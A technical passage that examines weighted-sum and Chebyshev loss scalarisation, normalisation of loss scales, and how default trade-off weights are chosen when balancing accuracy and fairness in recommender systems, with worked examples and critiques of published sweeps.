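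Near the ends of the curve, a small gain on one objective greatly worsens the other. At β = 0.99 the accuracy loss is 0.0001, and removing that last 0.0001 adds about 0.02 to the fairness penalty. Herrmann-Wicklmayr and Flaßkamp, in *Non-Extreme Individual Minima for Improved Pareto Front Sampling Efficiency and Decision-Making*, consider such points of limited interest to decision-makers because of this imbalance.

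### Pareto-optimal models that no weight selects

The reverse of the theorem isn't true, because a model can be Pareto-optimal without minimising the weighted sum for any β. The invented models in the first section included A, with an accuracy error of 0.80 and unfairness of 0.30, and C, with 0.92 and 0.10. Suppose that the model between them has an accuracy error of 0.84 and unfairness of 0.26. No model dominates it. But A has a lower weighted sum whenever β is above 0.5, and C has a lower one whenever β is below about 0.67. Together those ranges cover every possible weight, so the middle model never minimises the weighted sum.

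It never has the lowest weighted sum because it lies above the straight line from A to C, which passes through an unfairness of 0.233 at an accuracy error of 0.84. The original model B had an unfairness of 0.18, below the line, so it has the lowest weighted sum for any β between 0.5 and 0.75.

Such gaps cannot occur when both losses are convex. A loss is convex if its value at any weighted average of two parameter settings is no higher than the same weighted average of its values at those settings. With two convex losses, the trade-off curve bows towards the origin, and through any point on it one can draw a straight line that has all the achievable points on one side. The coefficients of that line are the weights that select the point, though one of them may be zero at an end of the curve. Engineers have long known that weighted sums can miss points when the curve is not convex, and *A closer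 look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997) examines this limitation.

Recommender losses are not convex. Suppose one user gives one film a rating of 1, and the model represents the user by a single number p and the film by a single number q. The squared error is (1 − pq)². It is 0 at both p = q = 1 and p = q = −1, but 1 at their midpoint, p = q = 0. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply even to the simplest matrix factorisation.

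Non-convex losses don't prove that a recommender's trade-off curve has a gap, because they can still produce a curve that sags everywhere. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) point out in *Position* that this is hard to check, because a developer would already need to know the curve near the desired level of fairness to tell whether it bulges there.

### A curve with only two reachable points

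Ramirez and colleagues give an example in which sweeping the weight finds only the extremes. A model has one parameter x, which runs from 0 to 90 degrees. Its accuracy loss is cos x and its fairness penalty is sin x. As x increases, the loss falls from 1 to 0 and the penalty rises from 0 to 1, so every value of x is Pareto-optimal. Plotted against each other, the loss and penalty form a quarter circle that bulges away from the origin.

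The table gives the penalised loss, cos x + λ sin x, for three coefficients.

| λ | x = 0° | x = 30° | x = 45° | x = 60° | x = 90° | Lowest at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.12 | 1.06 | 0.93 | 0.5 | 90° |
| 1 | 1 | 1.37 | 1.41 | 1.37 | 1 | 0° and 90° |
| 2 | 1 | 1.87 | 2.12 | 2.23 | 2 | 0° |

For every λ, the loss is lowest at an end of the range. Any β above 0.5 gives perfect accuracy with the maximum penalty, and any β below 0.5 gives the lowest accuracy with the minimum penalty. At 0.5 the two extremes tie, so a default of 0.5 would leave the outcome to chance.

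Choosing λ to match the slope of the curve at the desired point doesn't make that point the minimum. Suppose the developer wants a fairness penalty of 0.5, which means x = 30°. The slope there corresponds to λ = 0.577. With that coefficient, the line of constant loss touches the curve at 30°, but the loss there is 1.155, the highest value anywhere in the range, while the loss at 90° is only 0.577.

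A weighted sum can't reach a point on the curve if a straight line between two other points on the curve passes between that point and the origin. Training with an explicit limit on unfairness can reach such points.

*Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (Lin, Zhen and colleagues, 2019) shows the same limitation numerically. On an artificial problem whose curve bulges outwards, 100 runs with random weights failed to cover the curve. Ten runs of the paper's own method, which assigns each run a separate region of the plot, found solutions spread out along the curve.

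### What changes with three or more losses

The quarter circle is an artificial example, but Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) proved in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* that weighted sums can also miss points in a simple but real class of models. These networks predict k quantities from the same input, with a squared error for each. They have a shared linear layer with q units, followed by a separate linear output for each quantity.

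If the shared layer has at least as many units as there are tasks (q ≥ k), the network can reach the lowest error on every task at once, so the trade-off curve is a single point, which every choice of weights reaches. With fewer units, lowering the error on one task can raise it on another. When q = 1, the network reduces each input to one number, and each task multiplies that number by its own factor, which may be negative.

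Hu and colleagues show that the achievable combinations of errors then form 2^(k−1) curved surfaces, or four surfaces for three tasks. Some Pareto-optimal points lie in a valley where two surfaces meet. The weights must match the slope of the surface, but the two surfaces have different slopes there, so no set of weights can fit both.

They also work out when such gaps occur. For q = 1, a weighted sum reaches the whole curve if one can flip the signs of some tasks' best predictions so that no two tasks' predictions are negatively correlated. If no such flips exist, the sum misses part of the curve, under mild technical assumptions. A similar condition holds for q = k − 1. Three tasks whose predictions are all negatively correlated fail the q = 1 condition, because flipping one task makes two pairs positive but leaves the third negative. If the predictions are drawn at random from a symmetric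 distribution, the chance of passing falls very quickly as the number of tasks grows.

To test this, Hu and colleagues used data from a robot arm to predict three of its torques, with q = 1. They tried 100,000 random sets of weights and calculated the exact optimum for each, so imperfect training can't explain the result. The solutions gathered near the corners and edges of the plot, where the model does well on one or two tasks. The middle, where performance is balanced across all three, was largely empty. Two algorithms that search for steps improving every task at once did find balanced solutions.

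Two tasks always pass the theorem's test, because flipping the sign of one removes any negative correlation between them. In this linear setting, sweeping a single β therefore reaches every point on the trade-off curve, and gaps can appear only with a third loss, such as a second fairness penalty. These conclusions do not carry over directly to recommenders, because a fairness penalty is not a separate prediction task with its own output. Hu and colleagues acknowledge experiments in which well-tuned weighted sums matched or beat specialised algorithms on modern networks, and they call for a theory to explain this.

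### Minimising the larger of two errors

One remedy is to replace the sum with a maximum. Wei and Niethammer (2021), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front*, observe that nearly all methods that add fairness during training use a weighted sum and inherit its blind spots. Their alternative is Chebyshev scalarisation, which in the notation used here is

loss = max{β(A − A_min), (1 − β)(F − F_min)}

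A_min and F_min are the lowest values that each loss can reach by itself. At each moment, training reduces only the larger of the two weighted errors.

On the quarter circle, both minimum values are 0. The larger term is smallest when the two terms are equal, which happens at tan x = β/(1 − β). A weight of 0.5 gives x = 45°, and 0.366 gives x = 30°, a point that no weighted sum could reach. Each β gives a different point, so sweeping β covers the entire curve. In the plot, a right-angled corner replaces the weighted sum's straight line and can touch parts of the curve that the line can't.

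The weight determines the slope of the curve at the solution in a weighted sum, whereas in the Chebyshev version it determines the ratio of the two losses, each measured from its minimum. For the film example, β = 0.9 gives losses of 0.01 and 0.81 with the weighted sum, but 0.0625 and 0.5625 with the Chebyshev version. A developer who switches methods therefore has to choose the weight again.

Minimizing the larger of the two weighted errors, as the Chebyshev method does, may give a solution that is only weakly Pareto-optimal. Suppose two models have the same accuracy error of 0.5, and fairness errors of 0.2 and 0.4. With equal weights, the accuracy term is the larger one for both models, so they tie, even though the first dominates the second.

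Wei and Niethammer tested the method on classifiers that predict income or reoffending, after rescaling both errors. Their fairness penalty estimates how much gender or race itself affects the network's internal values. They trained 1,500 networks per method, one for each combination of 15 weights and 100 random splits of the data, and compared the results with a weighted sum that uses an adversary. The table shows how many of each method's 1,500 networks were not dominated by another network from the same method.

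| Method | Income (gender) | Income (race) | Reoffending (race) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chebyshev, penalty on last hidden layer | 44 | 33 | 89 |
| Chebyshev, penalty on all hidden layers | 27 | 27 | 53 |
| Weighted sum with adversary | 13 | 9 | 27 |

The Chebyshev versions kept more points, but the experiment doesn't show why. The two approaches use different penalties as well as different ways of combining the losses, and the unfairness measure used for these counts is closely related to the penalty in the Chebyshev versions. A better test would use the same penalty in both approaches and change only whether the losses are combined as a sum or a maximum.

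### Choosing between two models at random

A second remedy keeps the weighted sum and adds chance. Hu and colleagues combine two trained networks by using the first with probability t and the second otherwise. If their average losses are L₀ and L₁, the expected loss of the combination is

tL₀ + (1 − t)L₁

This holds for each loss separately, so changing t moves the result along the straight line between the two models in the plot.

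On the quarter circle, the weighted sum finds only the extremes (1, 0) and (0, 1). Choosing between them by a fair coin toss gives expected losses of (0.5, 0.5), both lower than the (0.71, 0.71) of the model at 45°. The points that the weighted sum missed are therefore no longer Pareto-optimal once randomisation is allowed, and a developer has no reason to want them. In the robot-arm experiment, random mixtures filled the gap in the middle of the plot and dominated the balanced solutions from the specialised algorithms.

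A recommender would have to choose between the models at random once per list, since mixing their scores within a list would spoil the ranking. Under some fairness penalties, this random choice does even better than the straight line. For example, if one model gives minority items 0.2 too much exposure on average and the other gives them 0.2 too little, each has an exposure penalty of 0.02. Alternating between them evens out the exposure over many lists, so the penalty on the average exposure is zero.

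But an average can hide unequal treatment. Two similar people who open a job site at the same moment may get lists from different models, which conflicts with individual fairness. Choosing the model again at each visit helps frequent users, but not someone who visits only once. The operator also has to store and maintain both models.

### Why real sweeps are ragged

Published sweeps rarely produce the smooth curves described in theory. In Wei and Niethammer's best case, only 89 of 1,500 networks (6%) remained after those outperformed by another network were excluded. They think the main cause is imperfect optimisation, which is unavoidable with deep networks. Gradient descent stops at a local minimum, where no small change reduces the loss, whereas the theorem requires the model with the lowest loss overall. Runs at neighbouring weights can end in different local minima, and one of them may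 be worse on both measures. Their networks also came from 100 splits of the data, so some probably did better or worse because their test set was easy or difficult.

Evenly spaced weights can also miss much of the curve. Suppose the penalty equals 0.01 divided by the accuracy loss, with both running from 0.01 to 1. Setting the slope of this curve equal to −1/λ gives an accuracy loss of 0.1√λ. The nine weights β = 0.1, 0.2, …, 0.9 then produce accuracy losses between 0.03 and 0.30. Losses above 0.30, which make up about 70% of the range, require weights below 0.1, and the sweep never tries those. The coefficients λ = 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 span the whole curve in five runs.

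Wei and Niethammer advise against evenly spaced weights for this reason and use roughly logarithmic spacing, but many of their weights still produced nearly identical networks. They call the choice of weights an open problem when the shape of the curve isn't known in advance. *Insights into Weighted Sum Sampling Approaches* (2024) analyses systematic and random ways of generating weights to avoid such redundant runs, but leaves the computational tests to a later paper.

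Another option, normal boundary intersection, spaces the results directly. It places evenly spaced starting points on the straight line between the two ends of the curve and searches from each one at a right angle to that line. In MIT lecture notes, de Weck and Willcox describe the resulting points as remarkably even, but warn that a strongly bulging curve can yield dominated points that have to be filtered out. Each search has to stay on its own path, which makes the method harder to run on a large network than an ordinary weighted sum.

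The theorem applies to the training losses on the training data, but papers on recommenders usually plot a ranking score, such as NDCG, on test data. Moving a chosen film from 500th place to 300th reduces the pairwise loss but leaves NDCG over the first ten places unchanged. A mild fairness penalty can also improve accuracy on test data if it stops the model from fitting quirks of the training data. So a bend in the wrong direction, such as Cofair's fourth level being both fairer and slightly more accurate than its third, doesn't contradict the theorem.

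### Two sweeps from 2026

*When Popularity Fails*, a November 2026 paper on a recommender that gives rare items more exposure, relies on the weighted-sum theorem. Its fourth proposition is that minimising the recommendation loss plus λ times an adversarial loss drives the solution towards the trade-off curve. The standard proof by contradiction it uses is correct for a global minimum. The paper then extends the guarantee to the local minima that gradient descent finds, but this doesn't follow from the proof.

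Gradient descent can stop at a model that another model dominates. Suppose both losses are the same function of one parameter, with a shallow dip to 0.5 at x = 0 and a deeper dip to 0 at x = 5. Any weighted average of the two is that same function. Gradient descent that starts near 0 stops at x = 0 with losses of (0.5, 0.5), although the model at x = 5 has losses of (0, 0) and dominates it. The proof by contradiction fails here because the better model is far away, and a local minimum only needs a lower loss than nearby points.

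No model close to a local minimum of the weighted sum can dominate it, because a dominating neighbour would have a lower weighted sum. The local minimum is therefore Pareto-critical, Lin and colleagues' term for a solution with no neighbour that is better on every loss. It may still be far from the trade-off curve.

Training with an adversary also does not minimise the sum in the proposition, because the adversary and the recommender push the adversarial loss in opposite directions. To apply the proposition, one would have to define the fairness penalty as the success of the best possible adversary and minimise the resulting sum.

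The paper's results on MovieLens-1M don't show the trade-off expected from the proposition. The table combines the paper's test of different λ values with its run without the adversary. Higher scores are better in every column. The hit ratio is the share of users whose held-out film appears in their top ten.

| λ | Hit ratio | Exposure fairness | Demographic parity score | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
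| 0 (no adversary) | 0.0792 | 0.595 | 0.415 | – |
| 0.001 | 0.0801 | 0.612 | 0.689 | stable |
| 0.01 | 0.0755 | 0.573 | 0.621 | moderate |
| 0.1 | 0.0698 | 0.523 | 0.530 | unstable |

The setting λ = 0.001 is best in every column, so it dominates the other three. Raising λ from 0.001 to 0.1 makes the recommender both less accurate and less fair. If training found the exact minimum at each λ, the fairness penalty could not rise as λ increased, so the theorem's conditions must have failed somewhere. Training had become unstable by λ = 0.1, which could explain the pattern. Another possible explanation is that the fairness scores measure how film genres are recommended, while the adversary's loss measures something else.

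These figures also cast doubt on the headline result of a 101.5% gain in fairness for a 2.1% loss of utility. The fairness gain is relative to a basic model without the synthetic histories or the adversary, but the hit ratio rose by 32% compared with that same model. The 2.1% loss must come from another comparison, which the paper doesn't identify.

*Aligning Performance with Contribution*, from October 2026, has a more thorough sweep of one hundred settings. Its recommender penalizes unequal losses among users who contribute similar amounts of useful data, and separately penalizes cases where a group that contributes more gets worse results. Accuracy was highest at λ₁ = 0.01 and λ₂ = 0, with an NDCG of 0.3444, and fell by about 5–10% at high settings of the two coefficients.

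The best setting has at least one nonzero coefficient, whereas the theorem would require both to be zero for the best training loss, but the difference is too small to mean much. In the paper's main comparison, the same recommender without penalties scored 0.3355 ± 0.0233 over five runs. If the second figure is a standard deviation, the average is uncertain by about 0.010, more than the gap of 0.009. The highest of a hundred noisy results is also likely to be partly due to luck.

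The coefficients also don't have their usual meaning in this system, because it trains with MoCo, an algorithm that keeps adjusting how the gradients combine to reduce conflicts between them. A λ of 1 therefore doesn't set a one-for-one trade-off, and the algorithm is designed only to find a Pareto-critical solution.

*Aligning Performance with Contribution* also plots the undominated settings and concludes that neither kind of fairness can improve without a loss of accuracy. The plots can't support this conclusion, because removing the dominated points from any scatter, even a random one, leaves points that get worse on one measure as they get better on the other. The 5–10% fall in accuracy across the full grid is better evidence of a real trade-off.

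## What happens when the two errors are on different scales?

Suppose a film site replaces its five-star scale with a ten-point one by doubling every rating. Prediction errors double, so squared errors become four times as large. DeepFair's fairness error stays the same because it compares indexes that always run from 0 to 1. If A is the accuracy error on the old scale and F is the fairness error, the loss with β = 0.5 is now 0.5 × 4A + 0.5 × F, which has the same lowest point as 0.8A + 0.2F. The recommender therefore moves along the trade-off curve towards accuracy, even though β hasn't changed.

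The curve contains the same models as before, because multiplying an error by a positive constant doesn't change which of two models has the lower error. The units only affect which model on the curve a given β selects.

### The normalised weight

Suppose that along the trade-off curve the accuracy loss A covers a range R₁ and the fairness penalty F covers a range R₂. Let a and f be the same two errors rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so that A = A_min + R₁a and F = F_min + R₂f. Substituting these into the loss gives

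βA + (1 − β)F = βR₁a + (1 − β)R₂f + a constant

The constant has no effect on which model is best. Only the proportion between the two weights matters, which is why *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization* (2026) can rescale any positive weights to add up to 1. Doing the same here gives the normalised weight:

w = βR₁ / (βR₁ + (1 − β)R₂)

To go the other way, and find the raw weight that produces a desired w, use

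β = wR₂ / (wR₂ + (1 − w)R₁)

Engineers use this second conversion routinely. *A bi-objective optimization framework for three-dimensional road alignment design* (2016) divides the user's weight for each objective by the difference between that objective's worst and best values on the curve.

Suppose the accuracy loss has a range of 2 and the fairness penalty a range of 0.05.

| Raw weight β | Normalised weight w |
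|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.29 |
| 0.024 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 |
| 0.9 | 0.997 |

A β of 0.5 gives accuracy 98% of the weight here, although it looks neutral. An even balance needs a β of about 0.024, or a penalty coefficient λ of 40. A developer who sweeps β from 0.1 to 0.9 only varies accuracy's normalised weight from 0.82 to 0.997, and may conclude that the fairness penalty has little effect.

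Differences in scale may also explain why published weights vary so much, even within a single loss. *Improving Recommendation Fairness via Graph Structure and Representation Augmentation* (2025) reports its best balance on MovieLens-1M with weights of 1, 0.1 and 30 on three loss terms.

### DeepFair rescales twice

DeepFair's accuracy error is a squared difference in stars, which can reach 16 if predictions stay between 1 and 5. Its fairness error is a squared difference between two indexes that run from 0 to 1, so it can't exceed 1. If both errors used their full ranges, β = 0.5 would give accuracy a normalised weight of 16/17, or about 0.94, and an even balance would need β to be about 0.06.

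Real errors rarely come near these limits. DeepFair ranks one user's unrated films by their blended error, so what matters is how much each error varies among those films. Take two invented films:

| | Accuracy error | Gap between indexes | Fairness error | Blend at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film P | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.295 |
| Film Q | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.405 |

Film Q is much closer to the user's index, but Film P ranks first at β = 0.5. Film Q ranks first only when β is below 0.21. Squaring adds to the imbalance because it shrinks gaps smaller than 1.

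Bobadilla and colleagues rescale the two indexes before training, which changes what the network learns. If both indexes had kept a range from −1 to 1, every squared gap would have been four times as large, and the same β would have favoured fairness more.

Rescaling the indexes separately also changes which film counts as the best match. A user's index is an average over many films, so users probably cover a narrower range than films do. Suppose users run from −0.5 to 0.5 and films from −1 to 1. A user at 0.25 and a film at 0.5 both become 0.75, so the film with zero fairness error is twice as "masculine" as the user. Bobadilla and colleagues say that a user at −0.8 should get films near −0.8, but the rescaled error is no longer smallest for those films. Changing β cannot correct this, because β only sets how much the fairness error counts, not how it is calculated.

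The second rescaling comes after training. Bobadilla and colleagues take the average errors at each β and stretch each curve to run from 0 to 1. This doesn't change the network, its recommendations or the β axis. One curve falls from 1 to 0 and the other rises from 0 to 1, so they must cross, whatever the units. At the crossing, both errors are the same fraction of the way up their plotted ranges.

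Bobadilla and colleagues don't explain how they chose 0.4 from these curves, but however they did, it is a raw weight that depends on measuring the errors in squared stars and squared index gaps. On the ten-point scale, the same recommendations would appear at β = 0.14, and the stretched curves would look the same apart from a shift to the left. They then move from 0.4 to a "balanced" 0.5, which treats the middle of the β axis as the middle of the trade-off, though nothing in the loss ensures that the two match.

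Reading R₁ and R₂ off the unstretched curves would not give DeepFair's normalised weight, because the plotted fairness error uses the average index of ten films, whereas the loss uses one film at a time.

### What to divide by

Methods for putting errors on one scale divide each error, or its gradient, by a reference size. Multiplying an error by four also multiplies its reference size by four, so the result doesn't change. The methods use different reference sizes, so a weight of 0.5 means something different in each.

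| Method | Rescaled quantity | Assumption | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min–max | (A − A_min) / (A_max − A_min) | both ends are realistic options | one end is extreme or arbitrary |
| Initial loss | ∇A / A at the start | the error starts near its worst | the untrained model is already fair |
| Mean and spread | (A − mean) / standard deviation | fluctuation reflects scale | one error is much noisier |
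| Largest loss | ∇A / (largest A + ε) | the worst case is representative | there is a single outlier |
| Gradient length | ∇A / ‖∇A‖ | equal pulls mean equal priority | the weight has to select a compromise |

Here ∇A is the gradient of A, ‖∇A‖ is its length, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The same formulas apply to F.

For min–max, a developer trains once for accuracy alone and once for fairness alone. *Generalized Normal Constraint (GNC)* (2026) calls the two results anchor points. The first gives the lowest accuracy loss and the highest unfairness, and the second gives the reverse. Because the fairness-only run ignores accuracy, many models can tie for perfect fairness, including one that shows everyone the same random list, so A_max depends on which of them training finds. Giving accuracy a very small weight in that run avoids this. With three or more errors,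 the worst value on the curve may not appear in any single-objective run, and *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (2025) notes that people use approximations in practice.

Wei and Niethammer describe standardising the two errors as crucial for their Chebyshev method. They also use a min–max formula, but they take the extremes from the training history. While training for accuracy alone, they record the lowest and highest accuracy loss on any mini-batch, a small random sample of the training data. They do the same for unfairness while training for fairness alone. The reoffending data cover 3,086 people, so with batches of 150 people and 500 passes through the data, two batches out of roughly 10,000 determine each range.

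The highest loss probably comes from the first few steps, before the network has learned much. Suppose the accuracy loss starts at 0.70 and falls to 0.30, while the fairest useful model has a loss of 0.40. The training history then gives a range of 0.40, but the trade-off curve covers only 0.10, so scaling by the training range gives differences in accuracy a quarter of the weight they would get from a sweep. The subtracted minimum also matters here, unlike in a weighted sum, because the Chebyshev loss compares the two rescaled errors directly.

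Dividing by the initial loss is simpler and needs no extra runs. *Multi-Gradient Descent for Multi-Objective Recommender Systems* (Milojković, Antognini and colleagues, 2020) uses the loss before training as an empirical maximum, so the rescaled loss nearly always stays between 0 and 1. This is reasonable for accuracy, because the pairwise loss starts at about 0.69, when the model can't tell items apart, and then falls.

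Fairness penalties often start small and grow during training, because an untrained recommender scores items almost at random and so gives both groups similar exposure. If the exposure penalty starts at 0.0001, dividing by that starting value multiplies the fairness gradient by 10,000, and equal weights then act like λ = 6,900 in the original units. Dividing is worse for the adversarial penalty, which starts near −0.69 per user. The negative divisor reverses the gradient, so training would make the user vectors reveal more about gender.

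The starting point can also make the method unreliable for the accuracy loss. In one experiment, Milojković and colleagues wanted more documentaries in the recommendations and started from a model they had already trained for relevance. An initial relevance loss measured on that model would be close to its minimum, not its maximum.

A third option is to divide each error by a measure of how much it fluctuates. *Emotion Collider* (2026), a paper on recognising sentiment, divides each of its eight losses by a running standard deviation. The method updates this value every 50 batches, keeping 99% of the old value and taking 1% from the current batch, so the starting value's influence takes about 3,450 batches to halve. The method doesn't subtract the mean, but doing so would make no difference in a weighted sum.

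Dividing each error by its spread gives more weight to a steady error than to a noisy one. In a recommender, a gap between a small minority and a large majority is noisy because each batch contains few minority users. The method would therefore give the fairness penalty less weight where the minority is smallest.

*APFEx* (Mondal, Ansari and Das, 2025) trains classifiers to be fair across combinations of attributes such as race and gender, and divides each gradient by the highest loss on any training example. With squared error on star ratings, one prediction of 5 for a film rated 1 would set the divisor to 16. If the average squared error is 0.8, the accuracy gradient ends up 20 times smaller than if it were divided by the average. A developer also has to choose some other maximum for the fairness side, because the definition uses the loss for one person at a time and a difference between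 groups can't be calculated from one person. A running maximum, one of the options in *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles*, can only go up, so one bad step early in training reduces that error's weight from then on.

### Gradients of equal length

Dividing each gradient by its own length seems the most balanced method, since both errors then have equal influence on the step at β = 0.5. *Not All Objectives Are Born Equal* (2026) uses a running average of each gradient's size to reduce noise, and shows that multiplying a loss by a constant then leaves its rescaled gradient practically unchanged. *Exploring the Potential of Multi-objective Optimization for Single-task Model Learning* (2026) points out that this kind of rescaling can change the direction of a step as well as its size. For example, the gradients (3, 0) and (0, 1) add up to (3, 1) before rescaling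 and (1, 1) after.

However, if both gradients are scaled to length 1, the weight in a weighted sum can no longer be used to select a particular compromise. Ordinary training settles where the two gradients point in opposite directions and β‖∇A‖ = (1 − β)‖∇F‖. With both lengths equal to 1, this equation becomes β = 1 − β. Every point on the trade-off curve satisfies it when β = 0.5, but no point between the ends does at any other weight.

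In the film example from the first section, where the accuracy loss is x² and the fairness penalty is (1 − x)², equal-length gradients make β select one objective instead of balancing the two. A β of 0.6 pushes x all the way to 0, and a β of 0.4 pushes it all the way to 1. At 0.5, x stays wherever it started.

Dividing each loss by its current value instead of its initial value causes a related problem. The gradient of A, divided by A, is the gradient of ln A, so training minimises β ln A + (1 − β) ln F, which is equivalent to minimising A^β F^(1 − β). In the film example with equal weights, this product is x(1 − x). It is zero at both ends and highest in the middle, so training leads to an extreme instead of a compromise.

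### One extra run can change the balance

Min–max ranges depend on which runs a developer includes. The first section had three invented Pareto-optimal models, A, B and C. Suppose the developer adds a fourth, E, from a run with a very small β. E is slightly fairer than C but far less accurate. The last two columns show the average of the two rescaled errors, where lower is better.

| Model | Accuracy error | Unfairness | Average without E | Average with E |
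|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.84 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| C | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| E | 1.40 | 0.08 | – | 0.50 |

Model B is the best compromise without E, but adding E makes model C clearly the best, even though B and C are unchanged. E widens the accuracy range from 0.12 to 0.60, which makes the difference in accuracy between B and C look small, while the unfairness range grows only from 0.20 to 0.22. As a result, an even balance corresponds to β = 0.27 on the raw errors instead of β = 0.63. DeepFair's stretched curves are sensitive to extreme runs in the same way, because they always include the runs at β = 0 and β = 1.

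A range can also be too narrow. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026) describes a recommender that samples several lists for the same request and applies min–max scaling to each objective within that group. If all the lists score the same on an objective, it sensibly drops out of the comparison. But if exposure scores range only from 0.2000 to 0.2001, the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, so a trivial difference in exposure counts as much as a large difference in clicks.

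Fixing the ends in advance avoids both problems. An operator could use the worst accuracy and the worst unfairness they would accept as limits, and keep them when new runs are added.

### Comparisons on the same recommender

Milojković and colleagues tested directly whether normalisation helps by training one type of neural recommender for relevance and revenue, on film ratings matched with Amazon prices and on Amazon book ratings. A weighted sum did significantly better when they divided each gradient by the initial loss, though they show the results only as plots. Normalisation should matter a good deal here because the revenue loss multiplies errors by prices, so its size depends on the currency.

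Their main method, multi-gradient descent, chooses new weights at each step to make the combined gradient as short as possible. This favours the objective with the smaller gradient. Given the gradients (1, 0) and (0, 10), for example, it puts 99% of the weight on the first. Without normalisation, the method did little better than training for relevance alone, which fits this behaviour if the prices made the revenue loss larger than the relevance loss. Mitrevski, Filipovic and colleagues (2021), in *Momentum-based Gradient Methods in Multi-Objective Recommendation*, say that such methods favour objectives with a larger scale, which is true of a weighted sum with fixed weights but not of multi-gradient descent.

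Mitrevski and colleagues compared two ways of scaling gradients on a similar recommender. The baseline divided gradients by the initial loss. The new version did this too, then partly replaced each gradient with one scaled by running averages, as in the Adam training algorithm. Hypervolume is the area (or volume, for three objectives) that a set of solutions dominates, so higher is better. Coverage is the share of the baseline's solutions that the new version matched or beat on every objective.

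| Test | Baseline hypervolume | New hypervolume | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films, two objectives | 13.16 | 13.68 | 100% |
| Books, two objectives | 1.28 | 1.34 | 100% |
| Films, three objectives | 17.54 | 17.02 | 49% |

The extra scaling helped with two objectives, but with three the hypervolume fell by 3%. It's hard to attribute the gains to scaling alone, because the running averages also smooth out noise between batches.

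*Robust Causal Discovery under Imperfect Structural Constraints* (2025), a paper on inferring causes from data, compared four normalisation methods and got the best results by dividing each gradient by both its length and the current loss. This result doesn't carry over to a recommender with a fixed β, because the paper combines the gradients by multi-gradient descent, which sets the weights automatically.

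Fairness research on recommenders has less evidence on scale. *Multi-FR* (2021) trains for accuracy and several kinds of fairness, and lists gradient normalisation as an optional step, but doesn't test its effect. Scale also affects which model it selects, because it does five runs and keeps the one whose largest loss is smallest. Suppose one run has an accuracy loss of 0.50 and a fairness loss of 0.02, and another has 0.49 and 0.10. The rule keeps the second run, although its fairness loss is five times as large. If fairness loss were measured in units ten times smaller, the two fairness losses would be 0.2 and 1.0, and the rule would keep the first run.

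### Three meanings of "equal"

People may call a setting balanced because the two losses are equal, because their gradients are the same size, or because the two goals matter equally. These can be three different settings. In the film example, if we measure the fairness penalty in units that make it four times as large, it becomes 4(1 − x)².

| What is equal | x | Accuracy loss | Fairness penalty |
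|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient sizes (raw β = 0.5) | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Loss values | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Normalised weights (w = 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

All three gave x = 0.5 in the original units. Changing the units changed the first two results but not the third, which is the advantage of a normalised weight. GradNorm, which Wei and Niethammer suggest as an alternative to their own standardising, aims for another kind of equality by adjusting the weights during training. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) uses a version in which each gradient's target size depends on how far its loss has fallen from its starting value.

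None of these settings shows that accuracy and fairness matter equally to anyone. *A bi-objective optimization model to plan vaccination campaigns* (2023) splits a weight into the importance of each objective and a scaling factor, and normalising addresses only the scaling factor. With a normalised weight of 0.5, the whole improvement in fairness along the curve counts as much as the whole improvement in accuracy, however large or small each is.

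Two job sites might each lose a tenth of their clicks by moving from the most accurate end of the trade-off curve to the fairest. On the first site, women's share of the well-paid adverts would rise from 40% to 41%, and on the second from 20% to 45%. Min–max scaling turns both gains into a drop in unfairness from 1 to 0, so w = 0.5 treats them as equally valuable. Someone who would accept the loss of clicks on the second site might well refuse it on the first.

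## How have default values been chosen, and do they carry over to other data?

Training requires a weight, and the easiest choice for a developer is a number that somebody else has used. "Default" can refer to the value a software library uses if the developer doesn't enter one, the value behind a research paper's main results, or the setting that every user of a live service gets until the company changes it.

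These values rest on different kinds of evidence. A library developer doesn't know what data people will use and mainly needs a value that lets the code run. Researchers have usually tried several values, but often on only one or two datasets. A company can watch how its own users respond, as Taobao did when its engineers adjusted the weights by hand during a live test. Problems arise when someone reuses a value for a different purpose without testing it again, for example when a placeholder from sample code ends up determining what a shop's customers see.

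### How DeepFair arrived at 0.5

Bobadilla and colleagues based their default on the stretched error curves from one experiment with MovieLens-1M. They chose 0.4, which they describe as balanced but leaning slightly towards fairness, and concluded from this that 0.5 "can be the default one".

The value 0.4 may have been chosen as the point where the accuracy and fairness curves cross. But the figure has one graph for gender and another for age, each with a separate fairness curve for every group of users. That makes at least four crossings, and they need not all be at 0.4. The value may instead have been chosen to minimize the sum of the stretched errors, but that minimum may be at a different β from any of the crossings.

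The change from 0.4 to 0.5 has even less support, whichever of the paper's two conflicting descriptions of its β values is right. If the values were 0.2 apart, the experiment tested 0.4 and 0.6 but not 0.5. If there were eleven values, it did test 0.5, but Bobadilla and colleagues preferred 0.4.

Moving β from 0.4 to 0.5 reduces the penalty coefficient λ from 1.5 to 1, so the fairness error counts a third less relative to accuracy. The most charitable explanation for this change is that 0.4 is close to the midpoint, which is easier to remember and explain. That would be reasonable if both errors hardly changed between 0.4 and 0.5, but the paper doesn't give the values needed to check this.

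Bobadilla and colleagues had a practical reason to want a default. They object that the threshold in their simpler filtering method needs fine-tuning, and their results support this. A threshold of 0.025 was enough to make women's predictions lean as far towards feminine films as men's had leaned towards masculine ones without filtering. Doing the same for older and younger users took a threshold of 0.05 on the same ratings.

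The paper calls the choice of β "straightforward and intuitive" by comparison. However, it uses a single β for gender and age without showing that the same value is best for both. It also leaves other datasets and demographic groups to future work, so it has no evidence that 0.5 suits any dataset except MovieLens.

### Values chosen for other systems

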